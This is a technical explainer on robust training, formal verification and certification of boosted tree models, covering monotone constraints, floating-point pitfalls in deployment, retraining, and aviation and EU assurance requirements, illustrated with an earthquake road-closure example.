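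Robust split selection scores each split by this worst outcome. A split on another feature that puts eight positives and two negatives on one side, and two positives and eight negatives on the other, has a gain of only 2.57. If no case lies within ε of that split's threshold, an attack cannot change the gain, and robust training chooses this split. Finding the worst way to move the cases can be slow, so some methods check only a few possibilities.

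In July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Robust Trees applies robust split selection to boosted trees, and Groot applies it to random forests. Robust Boost instead changes the boosting loss and uses one-split trees. The next table gives each method's median adversarial accuracy, with training time in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary boosted trees | Robust Trees | Robust Boost | Groot |
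|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.84 (0.1 s) | 0.87 (0.2 s) | 0.83 (11 s) | 0.86 (0.4 s) |
| Radar | 0.80 (0.2 s) | 0.80 (0.3 s) | 0.90 (36 s) | 0.92 (0.5 s) |
| German credit | 0.66 (0.2 s) | 0.70 (0.4 s) | 0.72 (15 s) | 0.69 (0.6 s) |
| Census income | 0.81 (0.4 s) | 0.85 (0.4 s) | 0.85 (287 s) | 0.84 (0.6 s) |
| Malware | 0.45 (1.9 s) | 0.46 (14 s) | 0.60 (442 s) | 0.58 (3.2 s) |
| Payment fraud | 0.03 (2.2 s) | 0.41 (3.1 s) | 0.78 (2,823 s) | 0.76 (2.5 s) |

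Robust Trees helped a lot on the fraud data but little elsewhere, and Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why. Robust Boost did better on most datasets but took about 70 to 1,300 times as long to train as ordinary boosting. Its fraud result also needs caution, because its ordinary and adversarial accuracy were both 0.78. The two accuracies are also equal for a model that always predicts the majority class, since no change to the input affects its prediction. Gerlach and colleagues warn that models can gain robustness by mostly predicting that class.

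Groot forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while Robust Boost models took about a tenth of their training time to verify. These times leave out tuning, which required training and verifying many candidate models. Boosted trees were generally faster to verify than forests, but the models also differed in size, so the training method may not be the cause. Robust training can even slow verification, as it did in Chandra and colleagues' glitch searches on models with 1,000 trees.

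### What each method guarantees and costs

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotone constraints reduce performance on five credit datasets. XGBoost lost between 0.1% and 2.3% of its AUC, far less than the 13 percentage points of accuracy that Kumar's XGBoost model lost under constraints. The next table compares these losses with those of the other methods.

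| Method | What training guarantees | What becomes easier to check | Accuracy cost in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone constraints | The direction of each constrained effect | Limits on the score | 0.1–2.3% of AUC on credit data, 13 points of accuracy on earthquake data |
| Fewer or shallower trees | Nothing | Most properties | Depends on the data |
| One-split trees | No interactions between features | L∞ robustness and limits on the score | None visible for Robust Boost, but real interactions are lost |
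| EBM | Interactions only between pairs | The direction of an effect | 2.4 points on earthquake data |
| Large-spread ensemble | Each feature affects at most one tree within the allowed change | Robustness, especially in L∞ | None for L∞, up to 3 points for L0 and L1 |
| Robust split selection | Nothing | Nothing in particular | No consistent loss |

A team should therefore choose a training method based on the requirement it has to prove. Robust split selection may produce a more robust model, but the team still needs a verifier to prove that the model is more robust.

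### When the constraint is wrong

Constraints can build a designer's mistakes into the model. If a team requires the predicted risk of death to rise with body temperature, the model can't learn that very cold patients are also in danger. Verifying the model against the same rule won't reveal the mistake, because it will only prove that the model satisfies the rule.

To measure the cost of such mistakes, Koklev also trained XGBoost models with the constraints reversed:

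| Dataset | Training rows | Constrained features | AUC loss, intended directions | AUC loss, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 3.8% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

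On the large datasets, an ordinary accuracy test would easily catch a reversed constraint, but it would be much less likely to catch a rule that is right for most patients and wrong for a few, such as the one about temperature. Koklev recommends leaving a feature unconstrained when its effect is uncertain or may be U-shaped, and plotting the unconstrained model's predictions first to look for such effects.

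The Polish data are harder to interpret. Even constraints in the intended directions raised the Brier score by about 13%, and reversed constraints lowered AUC only 1.6 times as much as the intended ones did. Koklev suspects that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of this size. Some of the chosen directions may also have been wrong.

Constraints can correct for chance patterns in the data. When a leaf holds few cases, chance alone can make a harmful factor look protective, and a constraint blocks that reversal. Koklev cites work by Altendorf and colleagues in which knowledge of the direction of effects improved Bayesian network classifiers when data were sparse. According to XGBoost's documentation, constraints can also improve predictions when there is a strong reason to believe they are true.

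Koklev's own results give this argument little support. On the German data, the smallest set, the change in AUC ranged from a 1.1% loss to a 0.5% gain depending on the library, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero. The only clear improvement was a 0.2% lower Brier score for CatBoost on Lending Club, the largest set. But these averages could easily miss a benefit in sparse regions, which contribute few test cases. A better test would remove a whole region from the training data, as Dimitriadis and colleagues did, and compare constrained and unconstrained models in that region.

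When a constraint greatly reduces accuracy, either the constraint or the data may be at fault. The Christchurch constraints probably removed patterns specific to a single earthquake, while the Polish ones may have removed real effects. Finding out requires evidence from outside the dataset, such as soil physics, records from another earthquake or the financial accounts of companies in another country.

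## From a verified model to an assured system

A proof about a tree ensemble covers a function from feature values to a score. In a deployed system, other software computes those feature values and acts on the score. Suppose a city uses the two-tree model of lateral spreading after an earthquake to decide which roads to close. Each prediction passes through five steps:

1. Instruments measure the shaking, and a database supplies the groundwater depth and the distance to the river bank.
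2. Software converts units, marks missing values and passes three numbers to the model.
3. Each tree compares these numbers with its thresholds and returns a leaf value.
4. The software adds the leaf values to the starting score.
5. It compares the total with the decision threshold and sends the result to whoever closes the road.

A solver usually checks the calculation from step 3 onward, in exact arithmetic. Errors in the first two steps, or in how a computer carries out the later steps, can leave a dangerous road open even though the proof is correct.

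### Units, missing values and the starting score

Suppose one district records groundwater depth in feet. A site with water at 1.5 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and a river bank 1.5 kilometres away should score 0.20, a yes. The database supplies a depth of 4.92, so the model treats the groundwater as deep and the score is −0.25. Any solver proofs about the trees still hold, because 4.92 is a valid input. A range check would miss the error, since depths in Kumar's data go up to 6.05 metres. Storing the unit with every value, and rejecting values without one, would prevent the error.

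Missing values cause a different problem, because a solver's variables normally always have a value. Programs often represent a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is above or below a threshold returns "false". A programmer could write tree 1's first test as "if g is below 2.5, go left, otherwise right" or as "if g is 2.5 or more, go right, otherwise left". The two versions agree on every number but send a missing depth in opposite directions. A converter must therefore copy the default direction that XGBoost stores at each node. An engineer can extend the proof to missing values by giving the solver a true-or-false variable for each feature that may be missing.

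The starting score is also easy to lose. Melissaris and colleagues describe a boosted model as two parts, the trees and the starting score. A program that exports only the trees therefore changes every prediction. Without the starting score of about −0.32 for Kumar's data, a site that should score −0.25 scores 0.07, and the answer changes from no to yes. If the file stores the starting value as a probability of 0.42 and the converter adds 0.42 as if it were log-odds, every score is 0.74 too high. A proof of monotonicity still holds after either mistake because all scores shift by the same amount, but a proof that the score stays below zero may not.

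### A reading exactly on a threshold

Computers store most fractions with a small rounding error. In the 32-bit format that XGBoost uses for features and thresholds, 0.42 becomes about 0.41999998689. The 64-bit format is far more precise. Suppose the instrument reports shaking of exactly 0.42 g at a site with groundwater at 1.5 metres and a river bank 1.5 kilometres away.

| Calculation | Reading | Threshold | Reading below threshold? | Score | Spreading? |
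|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.42 | no | 0.20 | yes |
| 32-bit reading and threshold | 0.41999998689 | 0.41999998689 | no | 0.20 | yes |
| 32-bit reading, 64-bit threshold | 0.41999998689 | 0.42000000000 | yes | 0.00 | no |

In C, writing the threshold as 0.42 instead of 0.42f is enough to cause the error in the last row. Readings of exactly 0.42 g may be common. If instruments report shaking to two decimals, Kumar's range of 0.33 to 0.57 g contains 25 possible values. With sites spread evenly across those values, one in 25 would have this reading.

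Rounding can also make a model's output differ from what was proved even when the reading and the threshold have the same format. A reading of 0.41999999 is below 0.42, so in exact arithmetic the site above scores 0.00. In 32 bits, the reading and the threshold round to the same number, so the reading is not below the threshold and the site scores 0.20.

An engineer can fix this by giving the solver the exact value of each stored threshold and applying the proof to the rounded readings. A rule about the original readings then needs a small margin. For example, groundwater slightly deeper than 5 metres may round to exactly 5, so a proof of the groundwater rule should start at 4.99 metres.

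### The order of addition

Because the computer rounds after each addition, the total can depend on the order in which it adds the trees' outputs. Suppose the starting score is zero and three trees return 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Adding them in that order in 32 bits gives about 0.0000000075, which is above zero, so the answer is yes. Adding −0.2 and −0.1 first gives exactly zero, so the answer is no. Software that adds the outputs in parallel may use a different order each time it runs.

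These errors are small enough to cover with a margin. With 100 additions and running totals between −10 and 10, 32-bit rounding changes the score by less than 0.0001. If a solver proves that the exact score never exceeds −0.0001, the computed score can't exceed zero, whatever the order of addition. A margin this small doesn't help when rounding changes the result of a threshold test, because the score then changes by the difference between two leaf values, which was 0.20 in the example with shaking of 0.42 g.

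### Preserving a model's meaning on an aircraft

Aircraft computers often can't run the software that trained a model, so engineers translate the model into code for the aircraft's processor. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail at which the translated model can match the original. The first covers only the mathematical formula. The second adds the number format, the third adds the order of every operation, and the fourth adds how the processor carries out and rounds each operation. A match at the fourth level makes the outputs identical to the last bit, but achieving it can require engineers to reconstruct the inner workings of one version of the training software.

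Valot and colleagues propose an error budget as a less laborious alternative. If the mean absolute error must not exceed 0.07 and the trained model's error is 0.053, the translated model will still meet the limit as long as translation changes no output by more than 0.017. The engineers calculate this allowance for every performance measure and adopt the smallest. They then compare the two models' outputs, which doesn't require knowing the true answers.

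They tested this on two neural networks for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight, and its smallest allowance was 0.008. The table shows the largest change in that network's output over 4,288 test cases.

| Number format | Largest change | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | yes |
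| 16-bit floating point, standard | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point, BF16 (fewer digits, wider range) | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | no |

Agreement on a sample of test cases is weaker evidence for boosted trees than for neural networks. A translated tree ensemble could match the original on thousands of test cases and then differ by a whole leaf value on the next, because that case lies on a threshold. Even for neural networks, Valot and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the sample with a proof of the largest possible change.

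Trees are easier to copy exactly, however. A comparison gives the same result on any standard processor if both numbers have the same format, so engineers mainly need to keep about a hundred additions in the same order. They can also check every threshold test. For each of the 2,280 tests in Kumar's full model, they could build inputs that reach it with the feature exactly at the threshold, at the nearest representable number on either side, and missing. That makes at most 9,120 cases, which a computer can run in seconds.

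### What retraining changes

A proof applies to one set of thresholds and leaf values, and retraining produces a new set. If two possible splits at the top of the first tree have almost equal gains, adding a few cases can change which one the software chooses, and with it every later split. Retraining on the same data may not reproduce the model either, because floating-point results vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, as Melissaris and colleagues note. A team should therefore store a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file with each proof, and configure the system to load only that file.

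A proof about a model can stop applying even if no tree changes. For example, the proof that the two-tree model never predicts spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres and the river bank is at least a kilometre away assumes a score threshold of 0. If the city decides that a missed danger is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to −1.61 and the model predicts spreading at all of these sites.

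A team that keeps the old trees and adds new ones can reuse part of its evidence. If it proved monotonicity tree by tree, it only has to check the new trees. It has to recheck any rule about the level of the score on the whole model. After full retraining, the team needs to repeat:

- the proof of every specification, with input bounds that fit the new data;
- the comparison between the trained model and the translated code;
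- tests of accuracy, calibration and coverage on cases the new model has not trained on;
- the choice of the decision threshold and of the limits for input monitoring.

Repeating the proofs can be quick. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani improved VoTE by checking a rough bound first and splitting a region only when the bound was inconclusive. This cut the verification time for the vehicle-collision model with 25 boosted trees of depth 15 from 576 seconds to 5. Accuracy tests alone are not enough after retraining, because a more accurate model can be less robust. When they increased the depth from 5 to 15, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 96.0%, but the share of robust test cases fell from 40.4% to 34.0%.

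In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose putting models and datasets under version control and considering recertification after every significant update. They applied their approach to an experimental system that recognizes vehicles from the air and found that the system had no structured process for updates after certification.

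### Proving how a model was trained

A supplier may want to keep a model's trees and training data secret from the customer. With ZKBoost, which Melissaris and colleagues published in February 2026, the supplier can still prove that the model came from the declared training procedure and dataset. The supplier first publishes cryptographic commitments to the trees and the data, which are codes that hide the contents but prevent the supplier from changing them later. The two parties then run a protocol that checks the starting score, every leaf value, and whether each split had the largest available gain. Because the protocol starts from the finished trees, it can check them in parallel instead of repeating the training.

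For 100 trees of depth five, over a fast local network, the proof took 19 minutes on a small breast cancer dataset, and the computers exchanged 52 gigabytes of data. On a larger forest cover dataset, it took 53 minutes and they exchanged 154 gigabytes.

A proof of training is not evidence that the model behaves safely. If Kumar had trained the unconstrained earthquake model with ZKBoost, the proof would have been valid, but the model could still have predicted lower risk for stronger shaking. A solver's proof about a model's behavior does not show how the model was made, and it would also hold if someone had written the model by hand or trained it on forbidden data.

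A customer who needs both kinds of proof must make sure they are about the same model. ZKBoost can't certify an ordinary XGBoost model because it uses its own version of the algorithm, with fixed-point numbers, bins of equal width and no special treatment of missing values. In tests, its accuracy was within one percentage point of standard XGBoost's. But a supplier who switches to ZKBoost has to train a new model, so earlier proofs about behaviour no longer apply.

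### An assurance argument for a boosted-tree component

An assurance argument connects a hazard to the evidence that the system controls it. The table shows one for the city's road closures, with illustrative figures.

| Part | In the road-closure system | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Cars use a road that has slid toward the river, or an ambulance can't use a safe road because the city closed it | Average accuracy that hides the dangerous cases |
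| Requirement | The system misses at most 1% of the roads that spread | A model that always predicts "no" and so satisfies all four of Kumar's specifications |
| Verified specification | Stronger shaking never lowers the score | Reversed effects and glitches where data are sparse |
| Statistical evidence | The miss rate and calibration on earthquakes not used in training | Distribution shift and overconfident probabilities |
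| Input-range monitor | A flag for missing, contradictory or out-of-range values | Constant predictions beyond the last threshold, and inputs outside the bounds of a proof |
| Fallback | The city closes every road within 500 metres of a river until someone inspects it | Abstention without a plan for the unanswered cases |
| Human review | An engineer inspects flagged roads and those where a small measurement error could change the decision | Jumps at the decision boundary |

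The numerical requirement should follow from the hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a requirement for a neural network that warns pilots about no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. Losing the warning is a minor hazard, with a limit of one failure per thousand flight hours. An analysis of possible causes allows missed signs on 4 in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign because an average flight passes two signs. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence from test data alone would take about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss.

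Pai defines the probability of failure as

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y(x)\}\,P(x)$$

where f(x) is the model's answer, y(x) is the correct answer and P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use. A solver can find inputs for which the answer breaks a specification, but only data about actual use can supply P(x). The violation of Kumar's specification C, for instance, covers a strip five metres wide. It would hardly matter if sites were spread evenly across the city, but it could matter a great deal for a road that ran along that strip.

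The Christchurch data come from a single earthquake, so they are weak evidence about the next one. Monitoring inputs can catch some differences, such as shaking beyond the range in the data, and a separate detector can catch unfamiliar combinations of inputs. But if the next earthquake shakes the whole city at 0.6 g, every site will be out of range at once, and engineers will not have time to review them all. The fallback therefore has to work for the whole city without review. The 500-metre rule can do this because it needs only a map, so a fault in the shaking data can't disable it.

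A reviewer also needs information the model did not use, such as a photograph of the road or a soil test. An engineer who sees only the prediction and its SHAP values could accept a faulty prediction, as in Kumar's example with deep groundwater. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly warns in a paper for aviation authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that operators may trust a system too much or too little.

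Combining the evidence into a single score can hide a gap in it. Sridhar and colleagues score each certification activity and convert the weighted average into one of five confidence levels, from "insufficient" (below 60 out of 100) to "optimal" (90 or more). Good documentation could then offset a failed robustness test. For the road-closure system, a violated specification should block approval until the team fixes the model or shows that another safeguard covers the violation.

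### What aviation rules require

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter requirements for software whose failure would have more serious effects. Pai explains that current software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process. A supplement to the standard, DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some testing.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) conclude that a neural network can meet all the requirements at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure affects safety. Their argument treats the trained model as a detailed design requirement, and Level D does not require checks on such requirements, so approval at this level would provide little evidence about the learned function.

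DO-178C requires engineers, at its higher levels, to measure how much of the code their tests execute. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one random input executed all of a neural network's code. This measure could be more useful for trees if a converter writes each threshold test as its own "if" statement, because full coverage then requires inputs that reach every leaf. If the converter stores the thresholds in a table and runs one short routine over them, a few inputs could again execute all the code.

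EASA's guidance for machine learning is more specific. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, calls for both proof and statistics:

| What the applicant must show | Evidence EASA expects |
|---|---|
| Robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a promising addition |
| That conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Specific verification methods, such as formal methods |
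| Performance on unseen data | A numerical bound that holds with a stated probability |
| Performance of the final software | Results on the test data, with any differences from the trained model explained |

Kumar's proofs for small tree ensembles covered the whole input range, so EASA is too pessimistic about such models when it describes formal methods for robustness as limited to local checks around individual inputs. EASA and Collins Aerospace also tried formal methods on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The summary of EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can support several certification objectives but that the tools need to scale better.

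Test data alone can bound a model's performance. With 10,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence, however complex the model is. This holds only if the cases in use resemble the test cases. The concept paper also rules out models that continue to learn in operation.

In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and accepted comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. In August 2025, its target publication date was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group writing the standard, now lists it as a draft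 due on December 31, 2026. According to Valot and colleagues, both EASA's guidance and the draft standard cover only functions whose failure would have effects classed as minor or major, which excludes those whose failure could cause a crash.

### Rules outside aviation

Other industries also combine proof with statistics. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends formal methods for software in the most critical uses and sets numerical limits for dangerous hardware failures. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) discusses a difficulty that aviation, railways and cars share: unlike ordinary software, a learned component gets its behaviour largely from data rather than from written instructions. Evidence that programmers followed the design is therefore not enough for a boosted model.

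In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes and the tests that each update must pass. The maker could then retrain a hospital model within the plan without a new application, but would still need to repeat any formal proofs for the retrained model.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. It calls for testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, but does not require formal proof. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). In aviation, the Act applies through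 the sector's own safety law, and EASA proposed detailed specifications for this in November 2025.
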